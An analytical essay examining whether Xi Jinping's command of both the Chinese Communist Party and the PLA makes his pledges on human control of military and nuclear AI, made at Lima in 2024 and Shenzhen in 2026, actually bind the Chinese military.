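# Whether Xi Jinping's command of both the Party and the military makes AI commitments bind the PLA

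## What the dual role is and what it would take for a pledge to bind the PLA

Since November 2012, Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party as general secretary and commanded the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). The Party governs China, and the PLA serves the Party rather than the state. This dual role has become relevant to AI policy because Xi now makes promises to foreign leaders about military AI. In Lima in November 2024, he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A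 week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

One view is that such a promise reaches the Chinese military more directly than a US president's promise reaches the Pentagon. Xi makes the pledge, and he also issues the military's orders, picks its generals and controls the investigators who can end their careers. No independent legislature or free press stands between him and the army. An officer who ignores the pledge risks his rank, his Party membership and possibly his freedom. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) attributes Xi's outsized effect on policy to the duty of national and local government bodies to carry out his agenda. The fullest version of the argument for the military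 is *Xi Jinping in Command* (2017), in which the Taiwanese political scientist Chien-wen Kou describes a deliberate concentration of power over the PLA in a single civilian. Kou was writing about control of the army in general, but it is natural to infer that if Xi has rebuilt the army to do what he decides, it should also carry out his decisions about AI.

Sceptics accept that Xi has the authority to enforce a pledge but doubt that he has the information, since he can punish only the breaches he hears about. *Large and In Charge* (Saunders and Wuthnow, 2019) found that the PLA controls military intelligence and information about its own capabilities and operations, and can choose what to share with the Party's civilian leaders. It has also been reluctant to share with ministries such as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so the diplomats who negotiate a pledge may be among the last to learn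 how units treat it. Officers whose units have fallen short also have good reason to keep quiet, because their reports would go to the people who decide on promotions and punishments. On this view, harsh discipline can make things worse by discouraging officers from reporting breaches.

Command authority doesn't settle which of these views is right, because a US president has it too. In April 2016, when Xi inspected the CMC's joint operations centre, Chinese state media gave him the same English title as the president, "commander in chief". One observer quoted by Mulvenon (2022), in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, drew the comparison with the American office at the time. Any Chinese advantage in binding the military must come from something a president lacks, most likely the Party's hold over officers' careers and its power to investigate them.

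A 2017 brief from the research organisation NBR gives the conventional scholarly view that the PLA is firmly under Party control. But an army that is loyal in that sense can still carry out an unwelcome instruction slowly, partly or only on paper, so the dispute does not depend on whether the PLA might rebel.

A pledge reaches the PLA when someone turns it into an order that units receive. It binds the PLA when it changes what units do even where they would prefer otherwise, and when someone finds and corrects breaches. Binding is much harder to achieve, and good behaviour alone does not prove it. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that articles in the *PLA Daily*, the CMC's official newspaper, kept insisting on human command authority even as the paper's enthusiasm for AI grew. The analysis treats this as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, and makes no claim about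 what officers privately believe. If officers do believe in human command, the PLA would have kept humans in command anyway, and nobody could credit Xi's pledge if it does so after Shenzhen.

### How the Party commands the army

The Party founded its army in 1927, twenty-two years before the People's Republic, and has never handed that army over to the state. Proposals to "nationalise" the PLA would make it answer to the country instead of the Party, and Party writers treat them as a foreign plot.

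On paper, China has two Central Military Commissions (CMCs), one belonging to the Party and one to the state. They normally have the same members, and the Party commission's chairman becomes chairman of the state commission after a vote of the National People's Congress, the legislature. This arrangement gives the army a place in the state constitution while leaving the Party in charge of the army. Xi meets foreign leaders as president of the People's Republic, but he has to act as CMC chairman to turn what he tells them into a military order.

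Inside the CMC, the chairman has the final say. Kou notes that this is unusual because Party committees at every level are supposed to lead collectively. The rule, called the chairman responsibility system, dates from the 1982 state constitution, under which the chairman "has overall responsibility for the commission". In October 2017 the Party added a similar provision to its own constitution, and the following month the CMC issued an opinion on what the system required of units at all levels.

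Military newspapers had been spelling out the details since late 2014. In Mulvenon's summary, the chairman plans and decides all significant questions of defence, and the forces carry out his decisions accurately and promptly. If something delays or obstructs an order, mechanisms for "supervision" and "inspection" are supposed to find the resistance and break it. That last provision matters most for an AI pledge, because the chairman's final say is enough to extend a pledge to the PLA, but the pledge could bind the PLA only if inspection works.

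Xi also has a country to run, so he cannot do much of this himself. Wuthnow (2017), in *The CMC General Office*, asked how a commission of eleven people, let alone Xi personally, could oversee an organisation of 2.3 million, and found that the General Office was much of the answer. It processes the CMC's communications and documents, arranges its meetings and conveys its orders. It is also supposed to check that subordinate bodies carry those orders out. Under Xi, it has taken over issuing military regulations from the old political department. In 2015 it distributed new auditing procedures with Xi's approval, and in 2016 it told units to meet the CMC's training objectives. It could well convey an order on human control of AI in the same way.

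The office also decides when and how information passes to and from the leaders. Xi worked there from 1979 to 1982 as a secretary to the defence minister Geng Biao. He later brought in Zhong Shaojun, a civilian aide from his years as a provincial leader, who received a military rank and became the office's director in 2018.

### The reforms of 2015 and 2016

Before Xi's reforms, the CMC ran the army through four general departments, responsible for staff work, politics, logistics and armaments, with seven regional commands below them. The department heads sat on the CMC, where they argued for their departments, and then carried out its decisions within them. The chairman's orders, and the reports coming back to him, therefore passed through powerful bodies with their own interests.

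In January 2016 Xi abolished the four departments and put fifteen smaller departments, commissions and offices directly under the CMC. Weeks later five theatre commands replaced the seven regions. The theatre commands now direct operations, while the army, navy, air force and rocket force build and train the forces. *Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes how the CMC itself shrank from eleven members to seven in 2017. The service commanders and the heads of logistics and armaments lost their seats, and the head of the military's discipline inspectors gained one.

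The reform's most useful change for the question of pledges was to move the inspectors, auditors and military courts out of the general departments, whose officers they were meant to watch, and have them report to the CMC. Interviews by Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discipline inspection system gives Xi a separate, direct chain of information, with its own assessments of commanders, political commissars (the officers responsible for Party work) and Party committees. The ruling party has investigators inside every major command, and a US president has no equivalent.

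Auditors from these bodies examined 4,024 officers of regimental leader grade or above between 2013 and 2015, according to *PLA Daily* figures that Saunders and Wuthnow cite. The audits led to 21 dismissals and hundreds of lesser penalties, and recovered 12.1 billion yuan. But the auditors were looking for waste and mismanagement. Knowing how to trace a missing payment does not equip them to tell whether a person or a program picked a target, or whether the person who approved it had time to think. To police an AI pledge, the CMC would need inspectors with different skills and access to different records.

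### The same two posts under Jiang and Hu

The dual role predates Xi. Jiang Zemin held both posts through the 1990s. In 2002 he handed the Party leadership to Hu Jintao but stayed on as CMC chairman until September 2004, so for almost two years the head of the Party did not command its army. Hu then held both posts until 2012.

Hu's years suggest that holding the two posts is not enough to control the PLA. The 1982 clause was in force throughout, and Hu had the same formal power over the military that Xi has now. Yet two CMC vice-chairmen ran much of the PLA, with Guo Boxiong handling command and Xu Caihou handling political work and appointments. Both took bribes in exchange for promotions. Kou concludes that they reduced Hu to little more than a figurehead. Some of the evidence for this appeared in the Chinese-language press after Xi had brought both men down, when the new leadership had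 reason to discredit the old arrangements. The general picture does not depend on that evidence, though. Mulvenon recalls that people mockingly called the system under Jiang and Hu the "vice-chairman responsibility system".

Deng Xiaoping chaired the CMC for most of the 1980s while other men served as general secretary. In Kou's judgement, the chairman's final say worked normally under him because officers respected his war record. Deng therefore controlled the army without the top Party post, whereas another leader struggled despite holding both posts.

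Xi has used the chairmanship more actively than Hu did. Saunders and Wuthnow count 53 publicised appearances at military events in Xi's first three years as chairman, against 36 in Hu's first three. Hu essentially approved the promotions his vice-chairmen put before him, whereas Xi reportedly interviews candidates for senior posts himself. Xi has also had some of the most senior officers investigated. If an AI pledge by Xi counts for more inside the PLA than one by Hu would have, it is because of these habits, which a successor would not automatically inherit.

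### Kou's remedy and what it leaves untreated

Kou explains all this activity as an answer to a principal-agent problem. The senior officers (the agents) know more than the civilian chairman (the principal) about their own intentions and performance, and the two sides want different things, so the chairman has difficulty getting the officers to do what he wants. Either condition would be manageable alone, because officers who shared the chairman's aims could safely know more than he does, and officers with other aims could do little harm if he saw everything they did. Jiang, Hu and Xi all faced both conditions because they took over the CMC without having had careers in military command.

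In Kou's account, Xi's remedy has four parts: stressing the chairman responsibility system again, creating new institutions, cultivating his image as commander in chief, and removing rivals while promoting trusted officers. Kou matches these to the standard tools of agency theory, which are choosing agents well, monitoring them and punishing them. On selection, 13 of 35 serving officers at the grade of regional commander in August 2015 had held senior posts in the Nanjing region, where Xi had built connections during his years in the nearby provinces. No other region accounted for more than five. On punishment, Kou counts 60 senior military and police officers dismissed between November 2012 and March 2016.

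The visits, transfers, dismissals and front-page tributes show how hard Xi worked to gain control, but they don't rule out a good deal of quiet evasion lower down. Kou concludes that the problem might return in a new form, because Xi would still lack the experience, time and energy to manage without the advice of trusted senior officers.

Other scholars question more sharply how much Xi can know. Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem*, argues that earlier rounds of reform were responses to two lasting defects, that the Party delegated too much authority to the military and supervised it too little. Taking back authority fixes the first defect but can leave the second in place. Saunders and Wuthnow suspect something like this has happened. They credit a new national security commission under Xi with sending some military situation reports to senior Party officials. But the link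 between the Party's civilian leadership and the PLA remains thin and runs mainly through Xi. The reforms brought no more civilians into military affairs, and the successors of the general departments kept enough influence to shape which issues came up for decision. Kou contrasts this with Washington, where the Office of the Secretary of Defense exercises civilian control on the president's behalf. The PLA has direct access to Xi, who has no comparable civilian staff to check what it tells him.

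The General Office only partly fills that gap. Wuthnow observed in 2017 that Zhong Shaojun was one man without a long career in the PLA, which limited how much of its inner workings he could understand and report. Units could also use familiar tactics such as withholding embarrassing details of their performance. The inspectors have a related weakness. Saunders and Wuthnow stress that the PLA's political commissars, Party committees and discipline commissions all consist of PLA officers, so they protect the Party's interests only as far as those officers put the Party first. Under Guo and Xu, some of the monitors took part in the trade in promotions.

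Mulvenon doubts the display of control and asks whether press releases have swayed outside observers. He reads Xi's camouflage uniform as a sign of weakness, since leaders secure in their command seldom need to dress for it. That is thin evidence about real power, but his point about incentives is better. He argues that almost every senior officer had some part in the old system of bribes, so loyalty and connections mattered as much as guilt in deciding whom investigators pursued, and everyone else learned to keep repeating the right slogans. A PLA source similarly told Saunders and colleagues that many of Xi's appointees were reluctant to make decisions and tended to pass them upward. Officers with these habits will endorse an AI pledge at once, but they are less likely to report that a new targeting system gives an operator too little time to comply with the pledge.

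Wuthnow (2025), in *Stabilizing the Boat*, argues that Xi won the army over not only through purges and intimidation but also by catering to the interests of senior officers, influential groups and the military as a whole. This is a reason to expect less of a pledge that would deny the PLA something it wants, as a serious limit on military AI would. According to RAND (2026), the PLA regards AI as central to "intelligentization", the programme for building AI into its operations and strategy, which is also a top priority of Xi's.

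### Four questions for any pledge

To tell whether a particular promise bound the PLA, one must know exactly what the leader promised, whether an order followed, whether the PLA's conduct changed and, if it did not, whether the leader knew.

The wording comes first because a vague pledge is hard to break. A pledge that humans will be "involved" in a decision might require an officer to approve each strike, or only to switch on a system that then selects its own targets. If the text allows both readings, compliance means very little.

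An order is harder to find in China than in most countries. The General Office, which would probably handle such an order, also oversees the commission that guards the PLA's secrets. A published regulation would be good evidence that a pledge had reached the forces, but the lack of one proves little. Without one, changes in training, equipment or official doctrine can serve as evidence, provided they come after the pledge and were not already under way before it.

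Testing whether a pledge binds the PLA means comparing its conduct with what it would have done without the pledge. A halt in some activity is stronger evidence that the pledge binds when the military gives up something useful by halting, and stronger still if the halt lasts after foreign attention has faded.

The fourth question separates two failures that look the same from abroad. If Xi knew that units were ignoring a pledge and let them, his command of the military was working and he did not mean what he said. If he did not know, he may have meant every word and the military evaded him. A foreign government has to make breaking the promise more damaging for an insincere leader, but if officers are hiding the breach from their leader, it may achieve more by making sure that evidence reaches him. Xi also has a reason to leave the matter unclear. Kou points out that fully obedient generals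 are less useful to a leader in an international dispute, because he can no longer point to hawks he must satisfy. By the same logic, a leader in full control cannot blame the army when a promise fails.

Outsiders can rarely answer this last question with confidence. In 2026, after the announcement of an investigation into CMC vice-chairman Zhang Youxia, the Chinese politics journal China Brief observed that information is much harder to get under Xi than in earlier decades. Outsiders usually have to infer the answer from whether the foreign ministry seemed surprised, whether the conduct stopped after another government complained to Xi in person, and whether anyone lost a post over it.

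## Lima, November 2024: the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons

The pledge that Xi and Biden made in Lima on 16 November 2024 is a single sentence. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed" that it was necessary to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is almost identical, but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Each government published the pledge in its own readout, and there is no signed text.

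In the American readout, the two leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese readout, which the ministry posted at 8:28 the next morning, omits this. Less than four hours later the ministry posted a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes it, so Beijing wasn't disputing the American version. But Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua follows the main readout. An officer who read only that report would have seen the pledge on nuclear weapons but nothing that applied to the PLA's other work on AI.

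The missing sentence would have required little of Xi anyway, because he was agreeing to language his own government had already used. In its 2025 submission on military AI to the UN under resolution 79/239, China recalls that in 2023 it urged all countries to take a prudent and responsible attitude to the technology.

The nuclear sentence is firmer but covers only the decision to use the weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes nuclear command, control and communications as including tracking the situation, planning, making decisions, managing forces and carrying out commands. Suppose an AI system interpreted satellite data, reported an incoming attack and ranked the possible responses, and Xi approved the top one four minutes later. A human would have made the decision, so both governments could say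 they had kept the pledge.

Descriptions of the pledge are often broader than its wording. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI, describes Xi as agreeing that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. That description could rule out using AI to guide a missile or assign its target, but the Lima sentence rules out neither.

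### The text China declined in Seoul

On 10 September 2024, about two months before Lima, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a "Blueprint for Action" with a line similar to the Lima pledge. The blueprint's text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls for human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. China had backed a milder text at the previous summit in The Hague. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

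In Lima a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan would not speak for Chinese decision-making. He said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had when the presidents met at Woodside, California, a year earlier (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, wrote that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months.

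Beijing may not have changed its mind. The Seoul blueprint also dealt with AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations and information warfare, and China could have objected to any of these. It could also have objected to the forum, since the Seoul summit was held outside the UN. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, rejects attempts to replace the UN as the place for arms control. Or China may have disliked the blueprint's nuclear wording, because "informing and executing" covers the warning systems and communications that the Lima sentence leaves out.

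A later vote suggests that the forum is not the whole explanation. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, China's preferred forum, adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) (resolution 80/23). The resolution took note of the Lima affirmation but went much further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole and urging nuclear states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, and China was among the 44 states that abstained.

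The abstention is not evidence of a plan to automate, since RSIS found China's reasoning similar to that of the other nuclear powers, all of which abstained or voted against. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain and France voted no even though the resolution records their own policy of human control over "informing and executing". Washington has also become warier of such texts. In February 2026, neither it nor Beijing endorsed the outcome of the next military AI summit, in Spain (RSIS 2026). China's record does suggest that Beijing was comfortable making a promise about the final decision, but much less comfortable making one about the systems around it.

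### Whether an order followed

Xi made the pledge as president, and only the Central Military Commission could turn it into an order. The Chinese readout lists two officials with him in Lima, neither of whom commands troops: Cai Qi, who runs the Party's central office, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister. Xinhua's Chinese text adds "and others", so an officer may have been present, but someone still had to pass the pledge from the diplomats to the military.

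There is little public evidence that anyone did so. China's 2025 submission to the UN commits it to keeping humans ultimately responsible and in control of "relevant weapon systems". The white paper, which came out a year after Lima, describes nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting in "the strictest and most accurate compliance" with the CMC's orders. That passage does not mention Lima and presents central command as settled practice.

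Both documents are written for foreign governments, and neither is an order to the PLA. Repeating the Lima sentence word for word would not have made either of them an order. They also do not show whether the defence ministry, the *PLA Daily* or the PLA's internal regulations took up the pledge.

Secrecy is one reason not to read much into the lack of a public order. A government that says little about why it is building more missiles is unlikely to publish instructions on who may fire them. The white paper was China's first on arms control in twenty years, but Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that fuller transparency about the arsenal and the thinking behind it was never likely. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear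 policy in about two decades, yet found that it gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for China's large nuclear build-up.

Xi may also not have needed to issue a new order, because the pledge could match orders the nuclear forces already had. According to the white paper, China already has strict regulations and technical safeguards against unauthorised or accidental launch. If units may fire only on the CMC's orders, a launch that a machine started on its own would already be unauthorised.

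The silence is therefore compatible with a secret order, with an old rule that made one unnecessary, and with a pledge that never went beyond the foreign ministry. It would mean more if it continued after resolution 80/23. China has always been open about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which it repeats in the white paper. A short public doctrine on AI and nuclear release would not reveal how many missiles China has or where they are. If China still declined to publish one, the most likely reason would be that it did not want others to hold it to the details, although the United States, judging by its vote against the resolution, seems equally reluctant.

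### Why this was an easy promise to keep

The Lima pledge fits the dual-role argument better than any other AI pledge because Xi can keep it mainly by not giving away power he already holds. The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the CMC, where he has the final say. A rule about drones or targeting software, by contrast, depends on thousands of officers, any of whom might ignore it.

The Party also has its own reasons to keep the decision to launch in human hands. It insists on absolute command of the army, and nuclear weapons are the army's most dangerous weapons. A system that could start a launch by itself would shift some of that command to the people who designed it, chose its data and maintained it, most of whom would be PLA officers and engineers. In Kou's account, the chairman's problem is that his generals know more than he does. Software whose reasoning he could not inspect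 would add to that problem, and he could not control it through promotion interviews and arrests, as he can with generals.

Chinese specialists were worried about AI and nuclear weapons well before Lima. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites Chinese articles from 2019 and 2020 on how AI could affect nuclear weapons and raise the risk of nuclear war. It also cites a July 2021 *PLA Daily* article on AI as a key variable in strategic stability, the conditions under which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or race for more weapons. One concern in this literature is that AI is a "black box", so in a crisis neither side could tell why the other's system had recommended something or predict what it might do.

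China would therefore probably have kept humans in charge of nuclear release even if Xi and Biden had never met. Sullivan came close to saying this of both countries when he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He defended the pledge as a basic principle the two governments could build on, and thought the long-term danger was that they would be unable to agree on anything in this area.

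That is a reasonable case for the diplomacy, but the pledge did not require the PLA to give anything up. Both sides were to "maintain" human control, which meant carrying on as they were. The PLA's compliance therefore would not show whether China's promises are reliable. There is no known change in the PLA's conduct after Lima that the pledge could explain, and there was little reason to expect one.

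MIRI lists Lima among the signs that China wants to cooperate on AI, together with a July 2026 speech in Shanghai in which Xi called for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Both are fair evidence of what Xi wants, but they don't show that his promise to Biden binds the PLA. The more firmly he already wanted human control, the less the promise would have changed what the PLA does.

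Xi had one advantage over Biden, which came from his tenure rather than his command of the army. Xi was staying in both his posts, while Biden would leave office two months later, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

### Pressure towards automation

The promise could become harder to keep. In the white paper, China says that it is improving its strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Early warning systems use satellites and radar to detect missiles soon after launch. If the warning is good enough, a country can fire its own missiles before the incoming ones land, which is called launch on warning. A missile from the continental United States would take roughly half an hour to reach China, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. In that time the PLA would have to detect the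 attack, rule out a false alarm, reach the leadership, get a decision and send the order.

China might want this option because it fears that its missiles would not survive a first strike. Yuan describes a Chinese concern that American surveillance using AI could find nuclear launchers on land and at sea and expose them to precise conventional or nuclear attack. Better American missile defences, also aided by AI, might then stop many of the surviving missiles. The less confident Chinese leaders are that enough missiles would survive, the more dangerous it looks to wait for the first explosion.

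The white paper does not announce a policy of launching on warning, and such a policy would be hard to reconcile with its commitment to "striking only after being attacked", because a launch on a false alarm would be a first strike. Early warning is also useful to a country that plans to wait until it is attacked, because it gives mobile launchers time to scatter. But if China moved towards launching on warning, it would have a strong reason to automate everything around the launch decision. Yuan reports that the PLA is interested in AI for early warning and command of nuclear as well as conventional forces, and that it expects AI to process data faster, improve its picture of the battlefield and shorten decision times.

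Chinese analysts regard the shorter decision time as a danger too. In Yuan's survey they warn that AI could misjudge an attack because its data are scarce or biased, or because an enemy has tampered with it, and that such errors could lead to pre-emptive nuclear use. RSIS adds that a system that does well in simulations may still fail in a real crisis, and that operators under pressure may trust a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, finds Beijing increasingly worried that new technologies will blur the line between traditional and modern warfare. This literature shows that Chinese specialists understand the risks, but it is much weaker evidence of what the PLA will buy, because an army can publish warnings about a technology and still buy it for fear of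 falling behind.

If only a handful of people can order a launch, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing them first. Yuan cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which devastated the country's top leadership within hours, as a demonstration of what AI now adds to military operations. A government that feared such an attack could authorise officers in advance to retaliate, or it could build a system that would retaliate automatically. A Party that distrusts its generals might prefer the automatic system, so its desire for control does not always favour human control of nuclear weapons. There is no evidence that China is considering such a system.

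Nobody has reported a Chinese breach of the Lima pledge, so there is no known case of Xi tolerating or missing one. The likelier problem, which would not count as a breach, is that AI becomes part of the warning system and Xi is not told how reliable it is. He would need to know how much of an alert came from a model, how often that model had been wrong and whether anyone had checked its conclusion by other means. He would have to get those answers from the officers who run the system, and they would have little to gain from telling him about its false alarms.

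## Washington and Shenzhen, 2026: the pledges on military AI

The pledge that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 covers far more than the one Xi made in Lima. Xi could keep the Lima pledge by retaining a decision about nuclear weapons that was already his, but a pledge about every major military operation would depend on officers throughout the PLA, which regards AI as central to its future. The public evidence of what Xi promised is also weaker than it was after Lima, because only the American side has mentioned military use.

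### The September summit

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a Xinhua text that the PLA posted on its English-language website, lists the results as China presented them. Under the seventh point, the two sides agree to establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Under a separate final paragraph, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

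Nothing in the list limits how either army may use AI. Summarising the AI results in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase suggests misuse by criminals and terrorists more than by a state's own armed forces.

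In the list, the two presidents endorse what their negotiators have worked out on trade, including tariffs, and "give instructions that they be implemented". The list has no such instruction on AI, although this was the drafters' standard way of recording that Xi had told his subordinates to act. The reason may be that a dialogue and a channel gave officials little to carry out beyond arranging meetings.

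Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. If a PLA drone running on AI software strayed off course and hit an American ship, that might be an AI incident, a military crisis or both. If the American call went to a civilian official in Beijing, that official would have to ask the PLA what had happened, and the PLA has a record of not sharing such information with civilian ministries.

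The two governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel but not on what to call the technology. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list kept "AI". In People's Daily Online's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice. The name hardly matters, but the White House had announced a joint decision on something that Beijing treated as an American preference. Less than two months later, Bessent was the only official source for a much more important joint decision.

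### The two militaries in November

Some analysts thought the summit mattered most for the lower-level contacts it set up. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, argued in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders. If that is right, a pledge on AI should eventually come up in meetings between the two militaries.

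The first of these after the summit was the fourth meeting of the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesperson, said in Global Times (2026) that the officers had discussed how to "deliver on the consensus" between the presidents, communicate better and avoid misjudging each other. Chen mentioned neither AI nor the September memorandum. The meeting came more than two weeks before Shenzhen, so the officers could not have been acting on anything the presidents agreed there. But the working group is the obvious place to discuss AI if the presidents want their militaries to do that.

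Another military meeting shows what such work could look like. From 18 to 20 November, as the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen, American and Chinese officers held their annual talks on maritime safety in Shanghai. In Guangming Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the transcript of a press conference on 26 November, Chen said that the officers had assessed how the two countries had implemented their rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air over the past year, discussed improvements and settled the topics for 2027. Pilots and captains may still ignore those rules, but they are in writing, the two militaries deal with them directly, and once a year each side can tell the other where it has fallen short. The reported pledge on military AI has no comparable written rules or annual review between the two militaries.

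### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese government's website published Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), that evening. Bessent gave his account to CNBC the next day, after returning to the United States.

| | Bessent, as quoted by Lawder and Chiacu | Xinhua |
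|---|---|---|
| Form | Remarks in a television interview | Official account of the meeting |
| Subject | Military decisions and major military operations | AI in general, with no mention of military use |
| Role of humans | A human must be "involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Status | Both presidents agreed | Xi said both countries should ensure it |

In Xinhua's account, the words "the two sides agreed" refer to an action plan on the bilateral relationship, not to AI. The line on AI is a remark by Xi about what China and the United States should do, and the account gives no reply from Trump. The remark is very close to the wording of Xi's Shanghai speech in July, so on the Chinese account he was repeating in Shenzhen a position he already held.

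The difference has two plausible explanations. The presidents may have agreed on military AI in conversation, and Chinese officials may have left it out of their readout, as they did in the main readout after Lima. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark, and Bessent may have told viewers what he took it to mean for the armed forces. Bessent presented the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to describe it in the strongest terms.

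Xinhua published its account a day before Bessent spoke, so its silence is not a denial. Bessent's own words are a better reason for caution, because in one short interview he described the agreement in three different ways, as if recalling a conversation rather than working from an agreed text. Lawder and Chiacu also mention "other safeguards" in the agreement but do not say what they are.

No known later document settles the matter. There is no known Chinese reply to Bessent, and no White House fact sheet on Shenzhen like the one from September. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend. A matching sentence in both governments' accounts of that meeting would give the pledge the same standing as the one made in Lima. The action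 plan mentioned by Xinhua could do more if it covered military AI.

### What an order would have to settle

Xi can pass a commitment down to the PLA only if he accepts that he made it. If he thinks he made a general remark about AI and humanity, he has no reason to send the PLA any orders, and a unit that automates its targeting breaks no promise he recognises. American officials might still believe that he had broken his word. His command of both the Party and the military doesn't solve this problem, because it affects what happens to a decision after he has made it.

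Even if Xi accepted Bessent's version, a staff officer drafting the order would have to choose among the three descriptions. The broadest requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a ship's computer choosing which of two incoming missiles to shoot down first. The second bars AI from being autonomous in "major military actions", but doesn't cover smaller ones. Under the third, no major military operation should be "launched" without a human. Udinmwen's paraphrase narrowed the agreement further, to a rule that AI should not launch major strikes on its own.

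These versions would allow very different things. If a Chinese commander ordered a naval blockade, software might then spend days assigning drones to approaching ships and deciding which ships to disable. The commander would comply with the third version because a human launched the operation, but he would break the first unless someone took part in each of those later decisions.

"Major" is also hard to define, because a small action can have large consequences. A single drone firing on an American patrol aircraft could start a war. An order that defined "major" by the number of troops or missiles would not cover that drone. Defining it by the risk of escalation would, but a young officer would then have to judge that risk, perhaps in seconds.

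Bessent's "involved" is weaker than Xi's "control". An officer who gets a message that a strike is about to happen is involved in it, but he controls it only if he can understand the message and stop the strike. Read literally, Xi's sentence therefore requires more than Bessent's, because it calls for control and applies to all AI at all times. It is also so general that almost any unit could claim to be following it. The PLA already describes its forces as under the absolute command of the Party, and an officer could sincerely conclude that this was enough human control.

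### What the defence ministry has said

The defence ministry speaks for the PLA in public and handles its contact with foreign militaries, but it commands no troops. Its statements are therefore weak evidence of what instructions units have received, although they indicate which of Xi's promises the military is willing to discuss in public.

On 16 September, a week before Xi's visit to Washington, Defence Minister Dong Jun addressed delegates from nearly a hundred countries at the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's international security conference. He called for more dialogue as rivalry grew in AI and outer space, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Infox.ru's *Китай призвал усилить международный контроль за искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reported that he also proposed wider international oversight of how countries develop and use AI.

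Outside oversight would address the central problem, since it could show foreign governments, and perhaps Xi himself, what the PLA was doing. But there is no sign that Dong was offering to open Chinese weapons to inspection. China had abstained nine months earlier when the UN urged nuclear states to publish their doctrines on AI. His speech fits China's long-standing habit of asking for international rules on AI while keeping the details of its own forces secret.

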